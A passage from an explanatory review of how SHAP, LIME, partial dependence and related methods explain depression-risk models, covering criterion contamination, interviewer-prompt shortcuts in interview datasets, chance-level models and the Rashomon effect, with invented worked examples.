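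Researchers can slip from describing what a model relies on to suggesting what would reduce depression. Ko, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Selection and Hybrid Deep Learning Models for Depressive Symptoms Prediction*, trained models on smartwatch and survey data from adults aged 55 to 85 in the South Korean city of Wonju. Longer night sleep tended to lower the estimates, and the researchers suggest that enough sleep may help reduce the risk of depression. That may well be true, but the models were trained to predict a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more, and one of the nine PHQ-9 items is about sleep. Sleep data could therefore help a model predict that score even if sleeping better did nothing for a person's mood.

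### The comparison group and correlated symptoms

Every SHAP value depends on the group the patient is compared with. In the next table, only that group changes. The model is the same, and so is the patient, who has both problems and an estimate of 0.55. Nobody in any group has financial strain.

| Comparison group | Baseline | Insomnia | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has insomnia | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
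| Half have insomnia | 0.275 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Everyone has insomnia | 0.35 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the patient is compared with the general public, insomnia appears to be the main reason for the risk. It contributes nothing when the comparison is with patients of a sleep clinic, because they have insomnia too. Both explanations are correct, but a GP who sees only the chart could take the second to mean that the patient's insomnia doesn't matter.

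Even in the simplest models, an input's attribution can change with the comparison group while its weight stays fixed. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution equals the weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the group's average.

Correlated symptoms cause a different problem, because it is unclear how SHAP should divide a change in risk between them. Suppose that insomnia and tiredness always occur together and half of the sample has both. A model ignores tiredness and gives a risk of 0.40 to people with insomnia and 0.10 to everyone else, so the average is 0.25. For a patient who has both symptoms, SHAP has to divide the rise of 0.15 between insomnia, which the model uses, and tiredness, which it ignores.

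Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average estimate among people who share the known facts. Under this definition, learning that the patient is tired changes the estimate as much as learning that they have insomnia, because the two always go together. Each symptom gets 0.075, although the model never uses tiredness. But this average is hard to calculate, so a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and fills in the unknown facts from people chosen at random. With the shortcut, insomnia gets the full 0.15 and tiredness gets 0.

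The shortcut more accurately describes how this model uses its inputs. However, it runs the model on hypothetical people who are tired despite sleeping well, and the sample contains no such people. The original definition avoids these combinations but gives credit to facts the model doesn't use if they tend to occur with facts it does use. A clinician would need to know which version the software applies before concluding that a model had used a symptom.

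Attributions can also depend on which of two correlated inputs an algorithm relies on during training. If the two carry nearly the same information, either one allows about equally good predictions. Ko and colleagues had several overlapping measures of sleep. Night sleep ranked first in two of their models and daytime sleep in another, while LIME explanations for individual participants also featured total sleep. They report that most of their selected inputs had low correlations, but at least one pair reached about 0.77. It would be safer to conclude that the models relied on sleep in general than that one measure matters most.

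### LIME: a simple model around one person

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model can be very complicated overall and still behave simply among people who closely resemble one patient. LIME fits a small linear model to that neighbourhood in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some of the facts removed or changed.
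2. Run the complex model on every copy and note its estimate.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the patient.
4. Fit a linear model to the estimates, using only a few inputs and paying most attention to the copies with large weights.
5. Report the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* with the lowest value of:

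Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the complex model's estimate for copy *z*, g(z) is the simple model's estimate, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a strict limit on the number of inputs. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the patient, and σ sets the neighbourhood's width.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can use the list to decide whether to trust the prediction. A list like this shows which facts most affect the model's estimates for this patient and very similar ones. They may matter little for other patients.

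The invented model shows how much LIME's values depend on σ. The patient with insomnia and financial strain has only four possible versions: both problems, either one alone, or neither. If all four have equal weight, LIME gives insomnia 0.20 and strain 0.15, the same as SHAP. If each change to the record cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, LIME gives 0.24 and 0.19, which add up to 0.43, more than the actual rise of 0.35. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME's values come close to how far the estimate would fall if this patient lost only one problem, which is 0.25 for insomnia and 0.20 for strain. That may be more useful than a SHAP value to a clinician who wants to know how much one fact matters to the current estimate, but the data don't determine the right width for the neighbourhood.

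Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's usual settings because developers choose them by rule of thumb, so the attributions may not add up to the estimate, or may fall when an input becomes more important to the model. They also found that one choice of weights, with no complexity penalty, makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. These weights are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the patient's facts, whereas LIME's usual weights are largest only for copies that keep nearly all. Kernel SHAP, one of the standard ways of estimating SHAP values, is a modified form of LIME that uses these weights.

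LIME's explanations can also be inaccurate if the risk model's estimates bend sharply even among people very similar to the patient, because no linear model will fit them well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and note that software can measure how well the linear model fits and show the result to the user. Clinicians should want to see that figure, because a list of reasons looks the same whether the fit is good or bad.

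The other weakness is that LIME creates its copies at random, so a second run can produce a different explanation for the same patient. Using more copies reduces this variation but takes longer. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, so a clinic could repeat the calculation to check whether the leading reasons stay the same.

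### Partial dependence: the whole sample

A health authority is more likely to ask how a model's estimates change with sleep or income across a population. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, described partial dependence as a way to answer such questions. To draw a profile for hours of sleep, a program sets everyone in the sample to four hours, leaves all their other facts unchanged, runs the model and averages the estimates. It then does the same for five hours, six hours and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. The height of the curve at the value *v* is:

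PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other facts of person i)

The sum runs over all *n* people in the sample.

In the invented model, suppose 20% of the sample have financial strain. With insomnia switched off for everyone, the average estimate is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22. With insomnia switched on for everyone, it is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39. The profile rises by 0.17, but nobody in the sample has an effect of exactly that size, because insomnia adds 0.15 for people without strain and 0.25 for people with it.

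An average can hide large differences between people. If exercise lowers the estimate by 0.10 for half of the sample and raises it by 0.10 for the other half, the average profile is flat, and exercise seems to make no difference. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposes drawing a separate curve for each person, called an individual conditional expectation curve. Here, half of the curves would slope down and half would slope up. Friedman considered the average a complete description only where an input's effect simply adds to, or multiplies, the effect of the others.

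Correlated inputs create a more serious problem. To calculate the profile at age 20, the program sets everyone's age to 20, including that of retired widows with grown-up children. The model then has to give estimates for people unlike anyone in its training data, and these count towards the average as much as the realistic ones. Apley (2016) demonstrates this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* with two inputs that are nearly equal in all 200 cases. To find the profile's height where one input is 0.3, the calculation pairs 0.3 with every value of the other, although in the actual cases the other is also close to 0.3. A simple equation of the right form might still give sensible estimates for the unrealistic pairs, but decision trees and other flexible models cannot be expected to, because they were fitted without any such cases.

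Another method is to average the estimates only for people who really are 20. This avoids including people who could not exist, but it mixes the effect of age with the effects of everything that goes with being 20, such as studying or living with parents. As a result, a model that used only employment would still appear to respond to age.

Apley proposes accumulated local effects, which avoid both problems by measuring small changes. To study sleep, the program might take only the people who sleep between four and five hours, run the model with each of them set to four and then to five, and average the difference. It repeats this for the people between five and six hours and so on, then adds the average differences together:

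ALE(v) = Σ (average change across each interval up to v) − constant

The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero. If the average changes are −0.06 from four to five hours, −0.04 from five to six and −0.02 from six to seven, the curve falls by 0.12 between four and seven hours. The calculation changes no one's sleep by more than an hour, so the combinations stay realistic. Subtracting two estimates for the same person also cancels most of the influence of their other characteristics.

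A recent survey of explanation methods, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), likewise recommends partial dependence for independent inputs and accumulated local effects, which are more robust, for correlated ones. In mental health, inputs will rarely be independent, because poor sleep, pain, loneliness and money problems often occur together. A policymaker shown a partial dependence profile should at least ask how many people in the sample had values near each part of the curve, and whether a curve of accumulated local effects has the same shape.

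### What researchers use

SHAP is by far the most common explanation method in research on depression. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, examined 20 studies of models that detect depression. They report that 70% used SHAP, 15% used LIME, 5% used both and 10% used neither. But their list of the studies has 13 with SHAP alone, two with LIME alone, one with both and four with neither. The 70% and the 15% therefore each include the study that used both, and by their list 20% used neither, not 10%.

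Some researchers attribute SHAP's popularity to its mathematical guarantees, and LIME's limited use to its instability, since its explanations can change with the random numbers or settings used. SHAP's guarantees cover how it divides credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, but not the choice of comparison group or the treatment of correlated symptoms.

Trelles and colleagues also found higher accuracy where researchers combined SHAP and LIME (p = 0.021). They rightly say that explaining a model cannot make it more accurate, and suggest that teams who use both methods work more carefully in general. But their list has only one study that used both, which is too little evidence to support even that explanation.

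### Whether the methods agree

The choice of explanation method matters little if different methods explain a model in much the same way. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) tested whether they do, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used 19-channel recordings from 70 patients with moderate to severe major depression and 70 healthy people. They trained a neural network five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the participants for testing. It classified 91% of people correctly, with an AUC of 0.98, though separating known patients from healthy people is easier than screening.

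They then ranked the 19 channels by importance with five methods:

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks;
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each input as the signal changes from a blank or random one to the real recording;
- GradCAM, which finds the stretches of a recording that most activate the network's last layers;
- occlusion, which blanks out short pieces of the signal and measures how far the estimate falls;
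- permutation, which shuffles one channel at a time and measures the same thing.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Integrated Gradients and GradCAM agreed closely, with a tau of 0.93, and permutation agreed with them at 0.89 and 0.87. DeepSHAP agreed much less with the other methods, at 0.36 to 0.44. Nineteen channels form 171 pairs. Two methods with a tau of 0.93 rank about six of those pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 51 at a tau of 0.40.

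The close match between Integrated Gradients and GradCAM offers limited reassurance, because the two results partly rely on the same kind of calculation. GradCAM cannot locate individual electrodes precisely, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with a calculation based on the same kind of sensitivity that Integrated Gradients uses. The agreement with permutation is better evidence, because that method works differently.

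DeepSHAP's low agreement with the other methods does not prove it wrong, since nobody knows the true importance of each channel in the network. Šarčević and Frid point to the methods' different assumptions, and note that DeepSHAP's results may depend on its comparison set of 40 randomly chosen training samples. They do not report testing this by drawing other sets of 40. The methods agreed more on the most important channels than on the full ranking. Several channels on the right side of the head, above the temple and towards the back, ranked highly under both DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

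All these rankings are averages over many people. Šarčević and Frid did not study explanations for individual participants in detail, and when they looked for important moments within the recordings, the results were unstable. The agreement a clinician would see for a single patient could therefore be lower than these figures.

Ahmed, Brahmacharimayum and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about SHAP and LIME in *Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data*. They trained an XGBoost model on movement data from wrist-worn sensors, and it distinguished depressed from non-depressed cases with 85% accuracy. They report that the two methods pick out similar inputs and that this increases confidence in what the model has learned. The inputs include the average strength of regular cycles in a person's movement, overall activity level, and how closely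 activity repeats itself over time.

Their evidence for this is weak. They ran SHAP on the whole dataset but LIME on only one test case for each task, and gave no measure of agreement. Because the SHAP ranking was averaged over everyone and each LIME explanation covered one person, the results could differ even if both methods worked perfectly, and a match could be luck. A proper test would run both methods on the same few hundred people and count how often they rank the same inputs highest, with the same direction of effect. Without one, a clinician cannot know whether SHAP and LIME would give the same reasons for the next patient.

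## What explanations reveal about faulty models

An explanation that is too unstable to guide a decision about one patient can still help developers find faults in a model before a clinic uses it. If an odd input ranks as the most influential, developers can test whether it reflects a real fault.

### Inputs that repeat the label

Some models predict depression partly because an input measures nearly the same thing as the label, a problem psychologists call criterion contamination. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) gives the example of a language model that rates depression from an interview. If the score used to check the rating comes from the same interview, the two will agree more closely than they should.

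Such an input often ranks high on a SHAP chart. *Identifying the most crucial factors associated with depression* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 93 inputs from a survey of 25,586 middle-aged and older people in China to predict scores on the CESD-10, a ten-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. Life satisfaction had the highest average SHAP value, at 1.1 points, followed by self-rated memory at 0.8. Readers can see the problem only if they look up the ten items, which include feeling happy, feeling hopeful about the future and having trouble remembering things. Both inputs therefore overlap with the questionnaire whose score they are used to predict.

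The researchers nevertheless call life satisfaction the most crucial factor, and suggest that controlling such variables could change people's level of depression. They tested removing inputs that overlapped with each other, but not inputs that overlapped with the label. They also filled in missing depression scores from the records of similar respondents, so some labels were probably calculated from the inputs. When they left out the people whose scores they had filled in, every model's error rose. The researchers attribute the rise to the smaller sample, but labels calculated from the inputs would also have been easier to predict, and a SHAP chart would not show that.

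In a Greek study, *Explainable Machine Learning in the Prediction of Depression*, Mimikou, Kokkotis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,227 adults and used a score on the Beck Depression Inventory as the label. Anxiety was the top SHAP predictor, and 56% of people with anxiety symptoms screened positive for depression, compared with 15% of the rest. The study's XGBoost model classified 98% of the test group correctly. But by the paper's counts, labelling everyone with anxiety symptoms as depressed would be right for 76% of people, and labelling nobody as depressed would be right for 71%. Logistic regression with all 15 inputs reached 80%. Something other than the overlap between anxiety and depression must account for the jump to 98%, and a reviewer would want to rule out errors such as the same records appearing in both the training and test data.

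The same chart shows two other signs that the model may be faulty. Living in a rural area lowers the predicted risk, although 38% of rural participants screened positive, compared with 17% of urban ones. Being female also lowers it, although slightly more women than men screened positive. Adjusting for age or education can reverse such patterns, but so can a mistake in coding the categories. Mimikou and colleagues instead present rural living as protective.

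The usual test for a suspect input is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. Salimi, Ghahramani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES*, using a US health survey of 37,959 people. They counted a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more as a positive case, and trouble sleeping was the top SHAP predictor. Without the three sleep inputs, the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.611, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The PHQ-9 itself scores sleep and tiredness, so someone who sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day scores 6 and counts as a positive case without any other symptom.

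In *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning*, the suspect input was a question about sadness or hopelessness in the past year. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.806 to 0.736 and sensitivity at the same cut-off from 53% to 24%.

Removing a suspect input can also help show that a model doesn't depend on it. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison and validation of machine learning-based screening models for elevated depressive symptoms*, worried that an anxiety score overlapped with the depression label in their model for dialysis patients. When they removed the score, the AUC at a second hospital rose from 0.932 to 0.944. The increase means little, because that hospital had only 24 positive cases and the paper elsewhere gives the original model's AUC there as 0.869. But the test gave no sign that the model depended on the anxiety score.

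A drop in accuracy shows that a model depends on an input, but not why. Poor sleep could predict depression because the depression questionnaire includes sleep items, or because poor sleep often precedes the illness. Salimi and colleagues cite evidence that people with insomnia have more than twice the risk of later depression. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could remove the sleep and tiredness items from the label and test whether the sleep inputs still predict the remaining items.

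In the Shenzhen study of anxiety in older people, Li and colleagues argue that the PHQ-9 was their top predictor because depression and anxiety really occur together. They note that the correlation between PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores was 0.62 in the whole sample but only 0.37 among people without anxiety. But they acknowledge that splitting a sample by GAD-7 score automatically lowers the correlation, so this is weak evidence against overlap between the two questionnaires.

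### The interviewer's questions as a shortcut

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but has little to do with the illness. Ordinary testing may miss this because the test data often contain the same correlation as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

The clearest case in depression research concerns DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of 189 recorded interviews. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated figure controlled by a person in another room, who chooses from 191 set prompts. Participants are labelled as depressed or not based on their score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on self-harm. Several teams had reported better results after giving their models Ellie's prompts as well as the participants' answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and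 colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that models could infer the label from the prompts.

They trained two kinds of model, Longformer, which is a language model for long texts, and a graph network that links words to the interviews containing them. They trained each once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's, using 107 interviews, and evaluated them on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed participants. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

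| What the model used | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answers only | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Ellie's prompts only | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Both versions must flag the person | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The score of 0.90 was the best reported on this dataset from text alone, and the researchers got it by deliberately exploiting the fault. The differences between scores are less impressive given that there were only 35 interviews. The graph network's scores correspond to five errors with the participants' answers and four with Ellie's prompts. It matters more that a model could do this well without seeing a word the participant said.

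The graph network itself provided the explanation, because it gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group. Burdisso and colleagues marked where the words linked to depression occurred in each interview. These words were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they were concentrated in one stretch after the halfway point, mostly in interviews with depressed people.

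A reviewer had to know how the interviews worked to interpret this pattern. In that stretch Ellie asks about past mental health problems, and a participant who reports a diagnosis gets follow-up questions, such as whether they still go to therapy. The model had learned to spot the follow-ups, which reveal what the participant answered. To confirm this, the researchers trained the Ellie-only Longformer separately on the first and second halves of each interview. It scored 0.60 with the first half and 0.84 with the second, which matched its score with the whole interview.

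In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in two more datasets. In ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, Longformer scored 0.98 with only the interviewer's words and 0.79 with only the participant's. In E-DAIC, where Ellie runs automatically, the graph network did slightly better with Ellie's prompts than with the participant's words, and Longformer did slightly worse.

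Watawana and colleagues also tested the models on the 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews reserved for final testing, where the results were much poorer. The graph network scored 0.62 with the prompts and 0.59 with the answers, while Longformer scored 0.53 with the prompts and 0.68 with the answers. The earlier scores were therefore too optimistic for both kinds of input, and the prompts do not always give better results than the answers. The researchers recommend using only the participant's turns or designing evaluations that detect the bias. Using only the participant's turns may not remove the problem completely, because an answer to a question about therapy reveals much the same information as the question itself.

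Other researchers have handled this bias inconsistently. Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, acknowledge it and report an F1 score of 0.90 on DAIC-WOZ, but they describe their sessions as containing both speakers' turns. Without a comparison with an interviewer-only version, readers cannot tell how much of that score comes from the interviewer's prompts. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) takes its speech and text inputs from the participant and treats the dataset as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence that a model is ready for clinics.

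Removing the interviewer still leaves other shortcuts. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, found that speech models did much better on DAIC-WOZ when recordings of the same people appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy fell sharply for new speakers, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise voices. The remedy is to put all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data, as *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) does throughout.

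In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) propose a way to make shortcuts easier to notice in models that classify sound recordings. Their software extracts the segments that most influenced a model, describes them in words and lists the recurring themes, so that a person can look for themes that should not matter. They tested it on general sound recordings, not clinical interviews.

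### Rankings from a model that has learned nothing

SHAP divides a model's estimate among its inputs whether or not the estimate is accurate. If researchers trained a model to predict coin tosses from patients' records, SHAP would still rank the inputs, and some of the top-ranked inputs would probably look plausible.

Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real patients in *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*. They followed 119 people who had therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) at a Berlin clinic, and used questionnaires, personal details and, for some patients, brain scans to predict who would benefit. One label they tried to predict was response, defined as a fall of at least 35% in the score on an OCD severity scale. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity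 and specificity) for this label was between 44% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The SHAP chart for response nevertheless looked reasonable. With the clinical inputs, the severity of checking rituals, a tendency to tire easily and education ranked highest. When the researchers added brain scans, measurements of brain structure made up most of the top 20. The SHAP values were small and varied a lot between patients, which was a hint that something was wrong, but a reader could recognise the fault only by comparing the model's accuracy with chance.

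Tochadse and colleagues made that comparison with a permutation test. They shuffled the outcomes among the training patients, so that any link with the inputs was accidental, then retrained the model and tested it on patients whose outcomes were not shuffled. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how often a model trained on shuffled outcomes did as well as the real one. None of their models passed the test, including those for their other label, remission, which reached 66% with clinical inputs. A sample of 119 may be too small to detect a weak pattern, so the result does not prove that therapy outcomes are unpredictable.

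The researchers warn that when a model performs no better than chance, its rankings are not evidence that the predictors are meaningful. Even so, they describe the top rank of executive functioning (planning and self-control) in one remission model as "of potential clinical interest". *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* similarly treats a student model's ranking for anxiety as exploratory because there were fewer than 100 positive cases.

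Comparing the two OCD labels also showed that one input, severity at the start of therapy, partly overlapped with the remission label. It ranked near the top for predicting remission but at the bottom for predicting response. Remission meant finishing with a score below 12, so someone who went from 14 to 11 counted as remitted after improving by only 21%. A model could therefore predict remission better than chance from how close patients' starting scores were to 12.

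### What explanations miss

Burdisso and colleagues suspected the prompts before they charted any words, but explanations help less when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading signals in datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. The three types of explanation they tested were ineffective when the user did not know about the signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a misleading signal that the model did not use.

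*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some methods may detect unknown signals, and proposes a way to measure how well each method does this. A screening model with a few dozen named inputs should also be easier to audit than an image model, because a reviewer can recognise every input. But the reviewer usually has to judge the explanation chart by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution-based checks rarely include a statistical test across the whole dataset, and offers one for images.

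Some faults may not be recognisable from an explanation. Suppose a model gives every man a probability ten percentage points too low. A SHAP chart may show that being male lowers the estimate, but the chart for an accurate model would show the same if depression were less common among the men in the sample. The AUC for men would not reveal the fault either, because the model would still rank them in the same order. At a cut-off shared with women, however, it would miss more depressed men. Developers have to compare sensitivity and specificity between groups at the cut-off the service will use to find this fault. Salimi and colleagues found almost identical AUCs for men and women, 0.718 and 0.719, but this does not show that the model misses the same proportion of depressed men as depressed women.

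Calibration needs a separate test too, because SHAP values add up to the model's estimate even when that estimate is far too high. In the same US survey, predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by 28 percentage points on average. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the model on a sample in which half the people were positive cases, compared with a quarter of the full survey.

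That training sample also shows how misleading a test on selected people can be. The researchers had picked people with clearly high or low PHQ-9 scores and kept those whom a preliminary model classified most confidently. The final model had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out cases from this selection but 0.726 on the full survey, although it used its inputs in the same way.

Only data from other sites can show whether a model will work at a new site. Salimi and colleagues trained a model on earlier survey years and tested it on later ones, where it had an AUC of 0.735. This suggests the model can handle changes over time, but it doesn't show whether the model would work in other clinics or countries. Tochadse and colleagues cite two studies of treatment outcomes in mental disorders whose models did better than chance on the original patients but failed on patients from other datasets.

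## Why equally accurate models can explain risk differently

A model can have none of these faults and still offer only one of several defensible explanations of a patient's risk. Another model trained on the same data may predict just as well from different inputs, and accuracy is then no reason to prefer either explanation. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

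Breiman was criticising statisticians who fitted one model and treated its weights as a description of how the data came about. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) restate his argument in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, asking how anyone can tell which explanation is correct when several models fit equally well and each implies a different one. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that those statisticians therefore could not determine which model had generated the data.

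### The set of good models

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest that this kind of model can achieve. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, define it as every model *f* in a class *F* for which:

error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε

The class *F* might be all decision trees with up to four endpoints, and ε is the margin within which models count as equally good. The data do not determine ε, but Marx and colleagues advise making it large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in practice. For example, if a model is 85% accurate in a test group of 400 people, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so there would be little reason to exclude another model for being one point worse.

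Mental health data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, or groups of different models with nearly equal accuracy, partly because many of the inputs are correlated. For example, a model that does not use loneliness can get much of the same information from sleep or money problems.

Noisy labels also enlarge the set. No model can predict a mistake in a label, so even the best one gets many people wrong, and other models can be about as accurate while being wrong about different people. Marx and colleagues prove that the best model and a rival can give conflicting yes-or-no results for a share of people no larger than twice the best model's error rate plus ε, because they can conflict only where at least one of them is wrong. The student model from Nice was wrong about 32% of people at its reported cut-off, so a rival within one percentage point of it could reach a different result for up to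 65% of students. The actual figure would probably be much lower, but more conflict is possible when the best model is weak.

### Two models and the same 1,000 people

Two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. In an invented example, a service has records on 1,000 people, 290 of whom have depression.

| Circumstances | People | With depression |
|---|---|---|
| Financial strain and loneliness | 300 | 200 |
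| Financial strain only | 50 | 15 |
| Loneliness only | 50 | 15 |
| Neither | 600 | 60 |

Model A flags everyone with financial strain, and model B flags everyone who is lonely. Model A correctly flags 215 people with depression and correctly does not flag 575 without it, so it is right about 790 people, or 79%. Model B gets the same totals. Both models therefore have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 81%, and they score the same on all the usual measures of accuracy.

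But the two models depend on different inputs. If the service shuffles the strain column, so that each person gets a randomly chosen person's answer, model A flags 35% of people at random and its accuracy falls to about 56%. Model B never uses strain, so its accuracy stays at 79%. Shuffling the loneliness column instead lowers model B's accuracy and leaves model A's unchanged.

The choice of model determines which of the 100 people with only one of the two problems get an interview. A man with debts and plenty of friends gets one if his clinic uses model A, but not if it uses model B. Fifteen of the 50 people in his position have depression, and model B misses all of them. Model A misses the same number of people with depression who are lonely but have no debts. No one made a mistake in building either model, but a patient could reasonably object that the result depended on an arbitrary choice.

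For the 300 people with both problems, the two models give the same result for different reasons. A GP using model A would see financial strain given as the reason and might suggest debt advice. If they used model B, they would see loneliness and might suggest a social group. Both explanations are completely faithful to their models, and both models are simple enough to state in one sentence, so neither a better explanation method nor a simpler model would resolve the difference. The GP can avoid the problem by asking about both financial strain and loneliness, but only if something prompts them to.

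Probabilities can conflict more than yes-or-no results do. Suppose each model estimates a person's risk as the rate of depression among everyone it flags, if it flags him, or among everyone it doesn't flag, if it does not. The man with debts then has a risk of 61% under model A and 12% under model B, while the true rate in his group is 30%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example with 400 artificial cases in which two models agree on every yes-or-no prediction, yet one estimates a case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A clinic that used such probabilities to decide whom to see first could put the same patient near the front or the back of the queue, depending on the model.

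### Measuring the disagreement

Models A and B tie for best only among rules that use a single input. A third rule, model C, flags people who have both problems and correctly classifies 81% of the 1,000 people. Of the 16 rules possible with two yes-or-no inputs, only A, B and C are in the Rashomon set when the margin is two percentage points.

Marx and colleagues propose two measures of how much the choice of model within such a set matters, both calculated against the model the service would otherwise use. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one of the other good models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose results would change if the service switched to a single other model. If the service uses model C for 1,000 people, switching to A changes the result for 50 of them and switching to B changes it for a different 50. Discrepancy is therefore 5% and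 ambiguity is 10%.

On real data the figures can be much larger. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, using models that add up weighted inputs and flag people above a cut-off. In the COMPAS data, the most accurate of these models was wrong about a third of the time, similar to the student model from Nice. With a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity can also differ between groups. For predictions of violent crime, it was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people, so the choice of model could change the prediction for a much larger share of African Americans.

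Two models can make the same prediction for every person and still rely on different inputs, so importance rankings need a separate measure. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) calculate an input's importance in every good model of a given kind and report the range, which they call model class reliance. The table shows this range for the invented example, measuring importance by how much accuracy falls when an input's values are shuffled.

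| Model | Accuracy | Fall when strain is shuffled | Fall when loneliness is shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 23 points | 0 |
| B | 79% | 0 | 23 points |
| C | 81% | 7 points | 7 points |

The ranges for strain and loneliness are both 0 to 23 points. A range that starts at zero shows that at least one good model does not rely on the input. If the range started at 10 points, every good model would rely on it, and a policymaker could be more confident that its importance was not just a result of which model the researchers chose.

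The usual test of a suspect input, removing it and retraining, can therefore miss that the original model relied on it. Donnelly and colleagues point out that accuracy will not change if other inputs are correlated with the one removed. If the developers of model A removed strain and retrained, they would get model B and lose no accuracy, even though model A depended entirely on strain. A small loss of accuracy shows that the input is replaceable, but the original model may still have relied on it. The model for dialysis patients that did no worse without an anxiety score may have relied on that score and then, after retraining, on something similar.

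The range itself can change a great deal with small changes in the data. Donnelly and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 124 cases. They drew 500 new samples from it at random, allowing repeats, and found the Rashomon set for each sample. The number of good models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One input's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good models did not rely on it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which made it look essential.

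Their remedy, the Rashomon importance distribution, averages over such samples:

RID(k) = average over samples of (share of good models in which the input's importance is at most k)

In the invented example, model C correctly classifies 20 more people than model A. In a new sample of 1,000 drawn the same way, this gap typically changes by about seven people in either direction, so model A stays within the two-point margin only about half the time. The same is true of model B. In roughly a quarter of samples, only model C is within the margin, so every good model uses both inputs. Averaged over all the samples, about 80% of the weight goes to models that use strain. That figure is more useful to a policymaker than the range of 0 to 23, which doesn't show how common each kind of model is.

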